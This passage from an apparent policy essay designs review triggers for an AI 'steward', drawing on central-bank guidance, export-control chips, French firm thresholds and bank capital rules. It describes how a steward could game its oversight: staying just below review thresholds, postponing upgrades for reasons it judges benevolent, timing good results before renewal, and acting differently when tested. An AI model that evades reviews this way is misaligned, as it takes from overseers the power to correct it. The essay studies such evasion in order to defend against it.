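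Bank staff had also lowered their estimate of the sustainable unemployment rate, from about 6.5% to between 6% and 6.5%. Measured from the middle of the new range, unemployment of 7.1% was about 0.85 percentage points above the sustainable rate, rather than 0.6. The staff had a good reason for the change, since long-term unemployment had fallen especially fast. But reviewers who can move the danger level as the indicator approaches it can usually find a reason to move it a little further away, and reviewers who depend on a steward would be tempted to look for one.

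The Bank of England's *Inflation Report May 2014* (2014) confirms that the August 2013 guidance had lapsed and that Bank Rate was still 0.5%. Financial markets hardly reacted when new guidance replaced it. Bank Rate did not rise above 0.5% until August 2018, more than four years after unemployment fell below the threshold.

Leaving rates alone was reasonable, because inflation had fallen to 1.6%, below the Bank's 2% target. The episode is a fair example of a review that finds no need for change, and people drafting a mandate should allow for that result too. If reaching a threshold ended the mandate automatically, a misleading indicator could remove a steward that most people wanted to keep. But if it required only a reassessment, a few reviewers could declare that all was well. A recorded vote, with the mandate lapsing unless a majority renewed it, would avoid both outcomes.

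### The Federal Reserve's dates and its 6.5% threshold

The US central bank, the Federal Reserve, first tried a fixed date. In August 2011, its policy committee said it expected to keep interest rates exceptionally low "at least through mid-2013" (*FOMC statement*, 2011). Three of the ten voting members dissented, preferring the vaguer phrase "for an extended period". The recovery was slower than the committee had hoped, and the committee moved the date to late 2014 and then to mid-2015 (Los Angeles Times, *Fed to tie interest rate to job gains*).

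In December 2012 the committee replaced the date with a set of conditions. The Federal Reserve (2012) expected to keep rates near zero at least as long as unemployment stayed above 6.5%, projected inflation was no more than half a percentage point above the 2% goal, and the public's long-term expectations of inflation remained steady. It described the conditions as consistent with its earlier date. Ben Bernanke, then its chairman, said the date and the conditions both implied a first rate rise in 2015, and in the Federal Reserve's projections 13 of 19 policymakers expected one that year.

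As in Britain, unemployment in the United States fell faster than policymakers had expected. In December 2013 they announced that interest rates would probably stay low until "well past the time" when unemployment dropped below 6.5%. In March 2014, when unemployment was 6.7%, the Federal Reserve (2014) removed the threshold and promised to consider a wide range of information, but said that its intentions had not changed.

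Janet Yellen, Bernanke's successor, gave the reasons in the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Chair Yellen's Press Conference* (2014). The threshold had been useful while unemployment was high, because policymakers could be sure that the economy was far from full employment. As unemployment neared 6.5%, they could no longer be sure, and the public wanted to know how they would decide after that point. Yellen still considered unemployment the best single indicator of the labour market, but the committee had never thought it sufficient alone. Narayana Kocherlakota, who voted against the March statement, argued that the new wording created uncertainty and weakened the committee's commitment to bring inflation back up to 2%.

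Unemployment fell below the Federal Reserve's 6.5% threshold in April 2014, but the Fed did not raise rates until December 2015, twenty months later. The last of its three dates, mid-2015, was within about six months of the decision. This favours dates less than it seems to, because the first date was two and a half years too early and policymakers had much more information when they chose the last one. Policymakers also used the thresholds only to rule out an earlier rise, not to promise one once the thresholds were reached.

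Both central banks abandoned their unemployment threshold shortly before or after it would have stopped constraining them. This did no harm to interest-rate policy, because policymakers kept meeting and could change course within weeks. Such a change would be more dangerous if a parliament held no reviews between triggers and could replace an indicator just before it reached its threshold. A mandate could prevent this by making any change of indicator or threshold trigger an immediate review under the old rule.

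### Knockout conditions

The Bank of England also listed three conditions, which it called knockouts, that would cancel the promise even if unemployment was still above 7%:

- the committee judged it more likely than not that inflation would be 2.5% or higher 18 to 24 months later;
- the public's medium-term expectations of inflation were no longer "sufficiently well anchored";
- the Financial Policy Committee, a separate body within the Bank, judged that low interest rates posed a significant threat to financial stability that regulators could not contain by other means.

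The knockouts protected the Bank from a promise that might become dangerous. They required the Bank only to reconsider, not to raise rates, and they could bring that reconsideration forward but never delay it. Exceptions in a steward's mandate should work the same way. Suppose a parliament promises not to reopen the mandate until employment falls below 60%, so that hospitals and companies can plan around the steward's services. A knockout could cancel that promise if inspectors found that the steward had exceeded its powers. An exception that let parliament postpone a review during a crisis would be far riskier, because the steward might have helped cause the crisis or might benefit from prolonging it.

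The Bank acknowledged a weakness in the first knockout. The Bank's inflation forecast depended partly on its estimate of the slack in the economy. If it overestimated the slack, it would keep rates low for too long and also forecast too little inflation, so the knockout might fail when it was needed. The Bank therefore added the second knockout, which drew on outside surveys and market prices. A steward's overseers would face the same problem if they used the steward's forecasts both to set a threshold and to decide whether an override applied.

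Overrides also add discretion. The first knockout had a numerical limit but depended on the committee's own forecast, and individual members could decide that it applied to their vote even if the majority disagreed. The second had no numerical limit. For the third, the Financial Policy Committee would first report its judgement privately, and the Bank would publish it within weeks. Outsiders could check some of this. In *Forward guidance by the Monetary Policy Committee* (2013), the Office for Budget Responsibility, the government's independent forecaster, compared its own forecast with the Bank's conditions.

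Nobody knows how the committee would have handled a breach, because none occurred. Inflation fell from 2.9% in June 2013 to 1.6% in March 2014, and in February the committee put the chance of crossing the 2.5% limit at about one in three. A mandate's knockouts would matter most when the steward was popular and the evidence against it was disputed. An independent inspector should be able to declare a breach without a parliamentary majority. If a majority were required, it could avoid an awkward review by finding that everything was still "sufficiently" safe.

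### False alarms and the Census question

An indicator can also reach its threshold when nothing in society has changed. The US Census Bureau regularly asks businesses whether they use AI. In November 2025 it broadened the question from the use of AI in producing goods and services to its use in any business function. The share of firms reporting AI use rose from about 10% to about 18%. If a mandate had required a review at 15%, the new wording would have triggered one.

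The new question was probably better, since a company that uses AI for its accounts or marketing does use AI. But a review triggered this way would begin with a false belief about how fast society was changing. Adjusting the threshold afterwards is also hard. If the new wording multiplies every answer by 1.8, a threshold of 15% becomes 27%. If it adds a constant eight percentage points, the threshold becomes 23%. One pair of figures is not enough to tell which is right. As with a new AI test, it would help to overlap the two versions, with the Bureau asking half of its sample the old question and half the new one for a year or two.

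Sampling error can cause false alarms even when the wording stays the same. Britain's unemployment rate comes from a survey with a margin of error of about ±0.3 percentage points at 95% confidence. If a review is due when unemployment rises above 7%, and the true rate stays at 6.9%, each reading has roughly a one in four chance of being above 7%. If the errors are independent, four quarterly readings give about a 70% chance of at least one false alarm a year. Requiring two high readings in a row cuts that chance to about 16%.

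Waiting for the second reading would use up three months of lead time. Parliament could avoid this by starting to gather evidence after the first high reading and cancelling the review if the second did not confirm it.

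## How triggers are gamed: chips designed to fall under export limits

Sampling errors and reworded questions can set off a trigger by accident. People who know where a threshold lies can also adjust their behavior to stay on the side they prefer. Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market for AI chips, did this openly after the United States limited chip exports to China in October 2022. Within a month, Chinese sellers were advertising an Nvidia chip designed to fall below the limits. Regulators took a year to change the limits.

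Export limits and review thresholds create a similar incentive to stay just below the line. A company can avoid needing a licence by staying below an export limit, much as a steward can avoid a vote on its future by staying below a review threshold.

### Two limits, and a chip that reached only one

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) set the first limits. The bureau, part of the US Commerce Department, required a licence for a chip only if it reached both of these levels, and it expected to refuse most applications:

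- a transfer rate, to and from other chips, of 600 gigabytes per second;
- a processing score of 4,800, which is the number of trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation.

A chip that performs 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers scores 4,800. The transfer rate matters because developers train large AI models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange data.

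Nvidia's A100 reached both limits. To make the A800, Nvidia reduced the transfer rate by a third and kept the processing speed the same. The scores below are based on Nvidia's published speeds, except for the H800, which is assumed to have the same speed as the H100.

| Chip | Transfer rate (GB per second) | Processing score | Licence needed under the 2022 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 600 | 4,992 | Yes |
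| A800 | 400 | 4,992 | No |
| H100 | 900 | About 15,800 | Yes |
| H800 | About half the H100's | About 15,800 | No |

Lee's *Exclusive-Nvidia offers new advanced chip for China that meets U.S. export controls* (2022) reported the A800 one month after the rule came out. Nvidia, which had known since late August that the government was restricting the A100, said that production had begun in the third quarter. By March 2023 the H800 had followed, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Prepares H800 Adaptation of H100 GPU for the Chinese Market* (2023). The figure for its transfer rate comes from an industry source quoted in Asia Financial's *Nvidia Tweaks Another Flagship AI Chip for Export to China*. Reuters' *Nvidia tweaks flagship H100 chip for export to China as H800* reported that Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent were already using the H800. Nvidia had good reason to hurry, since the restrictions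 threatened about $400 million of sales a quarter.

Designing a chip to stay within the limit was lawful. Nvidia told Lee that the A800 met the government's "clear test" and that nobody could program it to exceed the limit. The second point mattered because the rule also covered chips that users could reprogram. Regulators publish exact limits so that companies know what they may sell.

An analyst told Lee that the slower connection was a clear downgrade for data centres that link thousands of chips. But Nvidia lost less performance by staying under the connection limit than it would have by staying under the other one. According to an explainer by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the bureau came to believe that chips of this kind could "provide nearly comparable AI model training capability".

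### A year to change the measure

The bureau announced new limits on 17 October 2023, just over a year after the first rule and about eleven months after Lee's report. *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023) explains that the transfer rate no longer counted. A data-centre chip now needed a licence if it scored 4,800 or more, or if it scored at least 1,600 and had a "performance density" (its score divided by its area in square millimetres) of at least 5.92.

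The change from "both" to "either" closed the gap that Nvidia had used. The density test dealt with another gap, splitting a design into smaller chips. Suppose a chip scored 4,000 on 500 square millimetres of silicon, a density of 8. Cutting the design in half would give two chips that scored 2,000 each, but both would still have a density of 8 and need a licence. The company would have to cut the design into three to get below 1,600, and its customers would then have to connect three times as many chips. Mounting the pieces on one circuit board would not help, because regulators had counted all the chips on a board together since 2022.

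The bureau also created a band below the main limits. Exporters sending chips in this band to China had to notify the government and wait up to 25 days to learn whether they needed a full licence. For data-centre chips, the band began at a score of 2,400 if their density was at least 1.6, and at 1,600 if it was at least 3.2. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, came out in late 2023. Its reported speed of 148 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers gave it a score of 2,368, and it was not dense enough for the 1,600 line to apply. The government eventually required a licence for the H20 as well, as *U.S. Tightens Grip on AI Chips* reported in April 2025.

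The second rule also led to a chip just below one of its limits, but this chip was much weaker. The H20's score was less than half the A800's and about a seventh of the H800's, so the company had to give up far more processing speed to meet the new limits than the old ones.

The year between the two rules had some justification. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) responds to 43 public comments on 78 topics, and the bureau had worked on the new limits with its technical advisory committees, which include people from industry. Some commenters complained that the bureau had consulted too little before the first rule. The bureau agreed that consultation prevents unintended effects, but replied that six months' notice would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment and parts.

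Reviewers of a steward would face the same choice under tighter constraints. They would need expert advice to repair an indicator, and the steward would be the leading expert on most indicators. If the reviewers announced a new threshold months ahead, the steward could make its changes before the threshold applied. CSET reports that the Biden administration expected to update the chip rules every year. Yearly updates would be far too slow for a steward's thresholds if change happened at ten times today's pace.

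### Forty-nine employees

The chip case concerns one company with a few products, but economists have measured the same behaviour across a whole country. In France, many labour laws, including the duty to set up a works council, apply once a firm has 50 employees. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) examined data on French firms from 1995 to 2007.

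Normally, the number of firms falls smoothly as size increases, but the French data have a bulge just below 50 employees and a sharp drop at 50. Using a model in which more productive managers run larger firms, Garicano and his co-authors estimated that the laws must cost firms the equivalent of a 2.3% tax on labour to produce that pattern. In their main case, the resulting welfare loss was 3.4% of GDP, but only 0.9% if wages could adjust downwards freely.

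Some of the firms may have stayed small only on paper. *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees to get around the law?* (Askenazy, Breda and colleagues, 2022) compared the firms' own declarations with social security records and found a much smaller bulge at 49 employees in the records. A parliament that saw an indicator stop just short of its threshold would also have to ask whether real growth had been held back or under-reported, because the two call for different responses.

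A cost of about 2% of the wage bill was enough to produce a visible bulge. A steward, or a company that made its money from the steward's services, could lose far more in a review.

The bulge also let the economists detect avoidance without knowing any manager's motives. That method fails with a single steward and a single indicator. If the steward's computing power has grown 3.9-fold and a review is due at fourfold, reviewers cannot tell whether it stayed below the threshold on purpose. They could apply the method to the steward's decisions, which are numerous. Suppose the mandate requires a parliamentary vote on any directive that affects more than a million people. If auditors found 300 directives affecting between 900,000 and a million people, and only 40 affecting slightly more than a million, they would have good evidence that someone was designing directives to avoid votes.

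### Who would move a steward's indicator

Rost objects that a steward can shape the measures its overseers use, but others could also move an indicator for their own reasons.

A steward might avoid a review for unselfish reasons. Suppose its computing power is about to reach the threshold during an epidemic, and it predicts that three months of hearings would delay a vaccine and cause thousands of deaths. It could postpone an upgrade and stay at 3.9 times. Like Nvidia, it would have broken no rule. Whether an aligned steward would do this depends on what alignment covers. If it gives weight to people's wish to decide for themselves when to reconsider its authority, it should tell them about the epidemic and let them choose. If it mainly tries to protect their health and safety, it may regard the postponement as part of its job. A record of accurate predictions would make this second view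 seem more reasonable to it.

The steward's operators, who install its chips, maintain its software and report its figures, would have a motive to avoid reviews, which would mean extra work and perhaps the loss of their jobs. They could split one large change into several. If a review is due whenever the steward takes over more than 5% of public decisions in a year, they could transfer 4.9% a year, and after five years the steward would have taken over almost a quarter of public decisions without a review. Measuring the change since the last review, instead of year by year, would trigger a review in the second year.

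Operators could also describe a new steward as an update to the old one, so that a rule about successors did not apply. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) anticipate a similar move in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Their draft treaty, written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. It classifies all further training of existing models as post-training and gives it a separate, lower limit of 10²³. The draft also counts operations in whichever of two ways gives the higher total, so a developer could not lower a training run's total by changing the format of its numbers.

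Companies and regions that profit from the steward's rule would care more about when a review happens than about preventing it. A hospital group that wanted the mandate renewed could trigger a review just after a popular success by signing a contract with the steward large enough to push the indicator over the threshold. It could also hold back the contract until a scandal had passed.

Opponents would want reviews at the worst moment for the steward. Suppose the indicator is the steward's share of public decisions. A strike by civil servants would raise that share at once, because human officials would be making fewer decisions. A union that objected to the steward could strike in the week after a serious failure and force a vote while people were angry.

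### False triggers

Opponents could also trigger reviews repeatedly to wear people down. This would be hard if the trigger were national unemployment, but easy if it were the number of complaints against the steward. If each review freezes upgrades for three months, two false triggers a year would block upgrades for half the year, which a foreign rival might be willing to fund.

The steward's supporters could use the same method for the opposite purpose. Suppose false triggers cause four reviews a year, and a real problem arises once in ten years. Then only one review in 41 would concern a real problem. Reviewers who had found nothing in the first 30 would probably examine the next one less carefully, and some members of parliament would propose abolishing the trigger.

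Reviewers need a quick way to separate such cases. A two-week inquiry could provide the independent account of why the indicator moved, with full hearings only if it found a change that mattered. But whoever ran the inquiry could dismiss a genuine alarm. One safeguard would be to let a minority of the inquiry's members, perhaps a third, insist on full hearings. Another would be to re-examine a sample of dismissed alarms later.

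### Good behaviour before a known date

Nobody can bring a fixed date forward or delay it by moving an indicator, but everyone knows when it will come and can prepare. In *The Political Business Cycle* (1975), the economist William Nordhaus applied this idea to elections, where a government that wants to be re-elected can stimulate the economy shortly before the vote and put off the harmful effects until afterwards.

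Evidence that governments do this is mixed. In *Political budget cycles in new versus established democracies*, Brender and Drazen (2005) found that deficits rose in election years in a sample of 68 democracies between 1960 and 2001. The pattern disappeared when they removed countries that had recently become democracies. They suggest that voters with more experience of elections, and better information about budgets, do not reward the extra spending.

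People reviewing a steward for the first time would, like voters in a new democracy, have no earlier terms to compare, and much of their information might come from the steward. It could time projects to finish just before the review and delay unpopular decisions until just after it. Since it would plan better than any finance minister, this pattern might be harder to spot than a minister's.

Judging the steward on its whole term would reduce what it gains from a special effort just before renewal. Suppose its services earn a rating of 60 out of 100 in an ordinary year, and a special effort raises this to 80 in the last year of a four-year term. Reviewers who looked only at the last year would see 80, but the average for the term would be 65. Reviewers could also check the figures again six months after each renewal, and after two or three terms they would know whether performance regularly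 fell after the vote.

### Several indicators

Adding indicators makes a trigger harder to game only if drafters combine them correctly. The 2022 chip rule used two indicators but restricted a chip only if it reached the limits on both, so the second indicator gave Nvidia another way to design chips that the rule didn't cover. The table compares three ways to combine three indicators, assuming that each indicator has a 10% chance of a false alarm in any year and that their errors are independent.

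| A review is due when | Indicators to hold down to avoid it | Indicators to push up to force it | Chance of a false alarm in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one reaches its threshold | 3 | 1 | 27% |
| Any two do | 2 | 2 | 3% |
| All three do | 1 | 3 | 0.1% |

The first rule is the hardest for a steward to avoid, but the steward's opponents can also abuse it more easily than the others. A mandate could combine two of the rules, so that one indicator past its threshold would start the two-week inquiry and two would require a full review without one. The notification band in the 2023 chip rule worked similarly, applying a lighter procedure below the level at which the full one began.

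Real indicators are less independent than the table assumes. Training compute, test scores and the steward's share of decisions would all depend partly on how many chips the steward had, so an operator who delayed one chip delivery might hold down all three. Drafters should choose indicators that different people control and different agencies measure. Opinion surveys and court records would be harder to influence this way, although a steward that managed the news could affect the surveys.

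Any list also leaves something out. CSET noted that after the 2023 update, Chinese companies could still rent advanced chips through cloud services abroad, because the rules covered chip sales but not remote access. A limit on the chips a steward owns would likewise miss the chips it rents.

Scher and colleagues warn that a ban confined to machine learning might encourage researchers to invent methods outside its definition. Under their draft, any training run above 10²² operations may therefore use only techniques on an approved list, so a new method is forbidden until someone approves it. A mandate could likewise list the steward's powers and require a review before it acquired any others. This would also hold up many harmless changes while reviewers worked through them.

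### Inspections without notice and reviews without a trigger

A steward can't prepare for an inspection whose date it doesn't know. Suppose inspectors draw lots each month, with a one in twelve chance of examining the steward's records, so that they come once a year on average. A steward that misused its powers for six months would have a 59% chance of avoiding an inspection in that time, but one that did so for two years would have a 12% chance. About one three-year period in 23 would pass without any inspection, so the mandate would still need a final date.

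A parliament cannot hold a surprise vote, because it has to announce the vote, hear witnesses and give citizens time to form a view. Inspectors could still collect evidence without notice throughout the term, and the parliament could use it on a date that everyone knew.

AI systems can behave differently when they recognise a test, so inspectors should rely mainly on records of the steward's ordinary work. They should also draw inspection dates in a way the steward cannot observe or predict, and avoid using travel booking or other computer systems that it controls.

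People also need a right to call a review when no indicator has moved. A steward could keep every figure below its threshold, but it could not stop a set number of citizens or legislators from demanding a vote. This is the only remedy here that would work against changes the drafters did not foresee.

The threshold for calling a review should be low enough for a minority to reach, because a satisfied majority would seldom call one. The Chemical Weapons Convention goes further by letting any single member state demand a "challenge inspection" of another. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's executive council vote against it within 12 hours. Scher and colleagues model their own challenge inspections on this mechanism, but their draft has an Executive Council approve them. That council's proactive decisions require consensus, and its first members would be the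 United States and China. Read on its own, this article of the draft would seem to let either country block an inspection of itself.

In the convention's first 25 years, no state used its strong right to demand a challenge inspection, perhaps because a wrong accusation would have been embarrassing. Citizens who depended on a steward might be just as reluctant to sign a petition against it, particularly if it could see their names. Secret signatures, checked by an independent office, would help.

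Opponents could also abuse the right by setting off false triggers. A mandate could limit each legislator to signing one demand a year. If each demand needed signatures from a fifth of the members, there could be at most five such reviews a year. That is still more than a parliament could handle if each took three months, so drafters might prefer to limit each member to one signature every two years.

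### Thresholds that people can change

Any fixed threshold gives people a reason to stay just below it, so reviewers need to be able to move it faster than the US government moved its chip limits. MIRI's draft treaty lets the director-general of its technical body change the limits on training, the maximum size of an unmonitored group of chips, and the boundaries of restricted research. The change takes effect immediately if the matter is urgent and inaction would pose a security risk. It lasts 30 days, after which it needs the Executive Council's approval, and any member can veto it.

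This clause would have been quick enough for the A800, which became public a month after the limits it was designed to fall under. An official could have added an emergency limit within days and used the 30 days to persuade the council. The veto is the weak point, because a country whose companies gained from the old limit could block approval until the new one lapsed. The clause also does not prevent the director-general from reissuing a change every 30 days, which would make an emergency power permanent without the council's approval.

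A steward's mandate could adopt the procedure with two changes. The independent agency that measures the indicator should be able to tighten a threshold immediately but never to loosen it, so that nobody could use the emergency power to avoid a review. And if parliament has not voted on the tighter threshold within 30 days, the review should take place anyway, so that nobody could avoid it by delaying the vote.

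The draft also forbids some kinds of avoidance. Parties may not split up their chips to escape the rule that groups of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s must be in monitored facilities, or rotate small stocks of chips between sites to defeat monitoring. The equivalent for a steward would be a ban on any action taken to avoid a review. Inspectors would often struggle to prove that purpose, since the steward could usually give another reason for delaying an upgrade. If the steward had to report every decision in which the threshold played a part, an honest one would at least disclose its reasons.

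Drafters can also set the threshold where staying just below it achieves little. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need about a week to perform 10²² operations. At that rate, a developer who stayed at 16 chips would need about two years for a secret training run to reach the banned level of 10²⁴ operations. But this protection weakens as algorithms improve. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, 16 chips could achieve nine times as much after two years, so the limit on unmonitored chips would have to fall over time.

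## How triggers fire too late: capital ratios of failing banks

A trigger can fail even when nobody games it, because an accurate indicator can reach its threshold too late for useful action. American bank regulation has a long record of this. A 1991 law requires supervisors to act when a bank's capital falls to set levels. Hundreds of banks reached those levels in the financial crisis that began in 2007, and few had recovered by late 2010. Silicon Valley Bank had strong capital measures in 2022, the year before it failed.

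### The tripwires of 1991

A bank's capital is the difference between what it owns and what it owes. A bank with $100 million of assets and $92 million of deposits and other debts has $8 million of capital, and can lose that much before its depositors are at risk. If the bank fails, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) repays insured depositors from a fund and bears the loss.

After a wave of bank failures in the 1980s, critics accused supervisors of waiting too long to act. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, studied 72 banks struggling to meet minimum capital standards. GAO's *Bank Supervision* (1991) concluded that supervisors could and should have acted more strongly in 37 of those cases. Supervisors had wide discretion and preferred to work informally with troubled banks. GAO proposed a "tripwire system" that would require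 forceful action when banks engaged in specific unsafe practices.

Congress passed a version of this the same year, called Prompt Corrective Action. Supervisors must sort banks into five categories by capital and take harsher measures as a bank falls to lower categories. The table leaves out one other ratio that the law uses.

| Category | Capital as a share of risk-weighted assets | Capital as a share of all assets | Consequence |
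|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalized | 10% or more | 5% or more | None |
| Adequately capitalized | 8% or more | 4% or more | Limits on some kinds of deposit |
| Undercapitalized | Below 8% | Below 4% | The bank must carry out a plan to restore its capital |
| Significantly undercapitalized | Below 6% | Below 3% | Tighter measures, which can include new managers |
| Critically undercapitalized | Any | 2% or less, on a stricter definition of capital | Supervisors must generally close the bank within 90 days |

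A bank in either of the top two capital categories falls to a lower one if it misses any of the ratios its category requires.

In an important departure from GAO's proposal, Congress tied the compulsory steps to capital, even though GAO had complained that supervisors concentrated on capital and neglected whatever was using it up. Congress also told supervisors to set standards for management, loan quality and earnings, but let them choose whether to demand a plan from a bank that fell short. Supervisors made little use of that power.

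### What happened to 569 banks

The rule was little tested in its early years, as bank failures fell from 180 in 1992 to 4 in 2004 and no bank failed from June 2004 to January 2007. The crisis then tested it, and GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) traced what happened to every bank that fell into the lowest three categories between January 2006 and September 2010.

| Outcome by September 2010 | Banks | Share |
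|---|---|---|
| Failed | 270 | 47% |
| Open, but still undercapitalized or on the FDIC's list of problem banks | 223 | 39% |
| Dissolved with little or no loss to the insurance fund | 46 | 8% |
| Open and in neither condition | 30 | 5% |

Another 25 banks failed without first reaching any of the three categories. Nearly half of the failed banks that did reach one failed within two quarters of doing so.

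Congress wanted the rule to limit losses to the insurance fund, but all 270 bank failures that followed a trigger cost the fund money. The median loss was 27.7% of the bank's assets, compared with 29.1% for banks that failed without a trigger. After adjusting for the banks' financial condition, GAO found that losses were 1 to 3 percentage points lower for banks that had hit a trigger, a difference that could be due to chance.

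That comparison can't show what the rule achieved overall. The 25 banks in the second group were larger and may have had more capital but less cash on hand, and the banks in both groups operated under the same law. FDIC officials told GAO that many banks keep more capital than they otherwise would, to stay clear of the thresholds. Any failures this prevented would not appear in the figures. Unlike the French firms that stopped at 49 employees, a bank can avoid its threshold only by being safer or by appearing safer in its accounts.

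The delay comes from accounting. Suppose a bank has $100 million of assets and $5 million of capital, and borrowers stop paying on $10 million of its loans. If the bank will eventually recover only half of that money, its capital is already gone. But its reported capital falls only as it recognises the losses, which may take several quarters.

Other indicators worsened sooner. At the end of 2007, when only three banks in GAO's sample had failed, bad loans made up 3.2% of assets at the banks that would later fail and 1% at their healthy peers. GAO also built a statistical model from measures of capital, bad loans, earnings, ready cash and unstable funding. Using data from early 2008, the model estimated an average 20% chance of failure within a year for the banks that later failed without first setting off a trigger, compared with 3% for healthy banks.

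Supervisors had noticed many of the problems too. Of 252 failed banks that GAO checked, 82.5% had been on a supervisor's watch list within two years of failure. The median time between listing and failure was 631 days. Yet supervisors often took no enforcement action, or took it just before the bank hit a capital trigger or failed.

The poor results are therefore only partly evidence against fixed triggers. During those 631 days, supervisors were free to act on an early indicator but not required to, and they often did not. The capital trigger came too late, but supervisors had to act once a bank reached it. State regulators, who often faced heavy pressure to keep a local bank open, could point to the law when they closed one. The 90-day limit also gave the FDIC time to let buyers inspect a failing bank, which its officials said brought higher bids.

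The inspectors general of the bank regulators reached a similar conclusion. The Federal Reserve OIG (2011) found that supervisors had applied the rule appropriately, but that it had limited effect because it relied on capital and the downturn was sudden. GAO recommended that supervisors consider additional triggers, and they generally agreed.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Twelve years later, regulators had still not added any triggers based on measures other than capital. In March 2023, Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank failed within days of each other, at an estimated cost to the deposit insurance fund of $22.5 billion. Both had strong capital measures in 2022, according to GAO, so the existing triggers gave supervisors no reason to intervene.

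Silicon Valley Bank had bought large amounts of long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. Accounting rules let it leave most of those losses out of its regulatory capital until it sold the bonds. Most of its deposits were above the insurance limit, so customers had good reason to take their money out at the first sign of trouble. On 9 March they tried to withdraw about $42 billion, and regulators closed the bank the next day.

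GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024) found that supervisors had identified many concerns at the two banks as early as 2018. From 2019 to 2021, Silicon Valley Bank's assets grew by 198%, against a median of 33% for comparable banks. A rule requiring action when a bank doubled in size within two years would have applied at least fourteen months before the failure, but it would also have caught some sound, fast-growing banks.

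Supervisors rated Silicon Valley Bank satisfactory until they downgraded it in June 2022. They began work on an enforcement action that August, but GAO found that they still had not finished when the bank failed seven months later. According to RegReport's *Bank's board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023), the bank had 31 unresolved safety warnings by then, three times the average for its peers. Signature Bank's supervisors did not substantially downgrade it until the day before it failed.

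In its review, the Federal Reserve (2023) called the failure "a textbook case of mismanagement" and admitted that its supervisors had not fully appreciated how vulnerable the bank was becoming as it grew. When they did find weaknesses, they did not act forcefully enough to get them fixed.

GAO asked Congress to consider adding triggers that respond to unsafe practices before they damage capital, based for example on interest-rate risk, concentrated lending or poor management. It asked the Federal Reserve to set clear, measurable criteria for moving from a warning to an enforcement action. RegReport's *Weaknesses in process for escalating supervisory concerns need to be addressed* (2024) reports that in November 2024 GAO also suggested enforceable standards for corporate governance and risk management.

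Fifteen years after GAO's 2011 recommendation, the bank tripwires still depended on capital. Congress had not acted by February 2026. In August 2026, Federal Reserve staff said that they had trained examiners to write better warnings and were still evaluating the criteria. The FDIC had told its examiners in August 2023 to consider stronger action if a bank had not corrected a problem by the end of an examination cycle. That guidance would have required examiners to consider stronger action against Signature Bank in 2019, but they could still have decided against it. FDIC officials told GAO that they planned to make stronger action compulsory.

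### How far ahead a threshold must stand

A trigger leaves enough time only if people can finish their response before the danger arrives. Suppose an indicator doubles every d months, and that detection, review and action together take r months. While people respond, the indicator grows by a factor of 2^(r/d). If the dangerous level is D, the highest threshold that leaves enough time is:

T = D / 2^(r/d)

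Estimates of the doubling time for AI time horizons range from seven months to 89 days. If a response takes twelve months, the threshold must be set at about a third of the dangerous level under the slowest estimate, an eighth under an intermediate one, and a seventeenth under the fastest. The table gives the threshold as a percentage for faster and slower responses.

| Time needed to respond | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 89 days |
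|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 74% | 59% | 49% |
| 6 months | 55% | 35% | 24% |
| 12 months | 30% | 13% | 6% |
| 24 months | 9% | 1.6% | 0.3% |

Drafters who overestimate the doubling time lose much of the margin they planned. If they assume seven months and the true figure is four, the indicator passes the dangerous level less than seven months after the trigger fires. By the time they complete the twelve-month response, the indicator is at 2.4 times that level.

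A faster response allows a higher threshold. Freezing change during the review does too, because the indicator then grows only until people detect that it has crossed the threshold. If the indicator doubles every four months and detection takes one month, a freeze that stopped all growth would allow a threshold at 84% of the dangerous level instead of 13%.

GAO's figures for bad loans allow a rough test of the formula. At the banks that later failed, bad loans rose from 1.29% of assets in early 2007 to 4.54% a year later, doubling every 6.6 months. If 10% is the dangerous level and a response takes twelve months, the formula gives a threshold of 2.8%. These banks as a group passed 2.8% in the last quarter of 2007 and 10% in the first quarter of 2009, so supervisors would have had about fifteen months. The extra time was luck, because growth slowed in 2008, and nobody in early 2007 could have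 known the growth rate.

In the same figures, the healthy banks had also passed 2.8% by the second quarter of 2009. A rule strict enough to flag the failing banks in time would eventually have flagged the typical healthy bank too.

A low threshold leaves more time for an indicator to stop growing by itself before it reaches a dangerous level. Suppose that each time the indicator doubles, there is a one in five chance that it stalls before doubling again. From a third of the dangerous level, it reaches that level about 68% of the time. From a seventeenth, it does so only 40% of the time, so most reviews would concern a danger that never came. Prompt Corrective Action limits the harm from such mistakes by first requiring a plan from the bank and closing the bank only as a last step. A mandate could likewise begin with steps that are cheap and easy to reverse, such as funding a reserve staff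 or collecting evidence.

### Sudden jumps

The formula assumes smooth growth, but failing banks often deteriorated in sudden jumps. Supervisors rate banks from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). Among the 292 failed banks whose ratings GAO reviewed, 65% skipped past a 3 in a single quarter, for instance by falling from 2 to 4. AI capabilities can jump the same way when a developer releases a new model or gives an existing one better tools.

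Drafters can allow for a jump of known size by dividing the threshold by that size. If the indicator doubles every four months and a response takes twelve months, the threshold needs to be an eighth of the dangerous level. If a single release might also multiply the indicator by four, the threshold needs to be one thirty-second of that level. If the indicator is above this lower threshold when drafters calculate it, the review is already overdue.

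No such adjustment would have helped with Silicon Valley Bank's withdrawals, which went from manageable to fatal in a day. Supervisors needed to watch the conditions that made a run possible, including the bank's growth, bonds and uninsured deposits, which they could measure long before anyone panicked. Similarly, before giving a steward access to a particular network or a new group of chips, people would ask what it could do within a week of getting that access, and would hold the review then. This fails if the steward can get the access without their permission.

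### A flood plan with a lead time of decades

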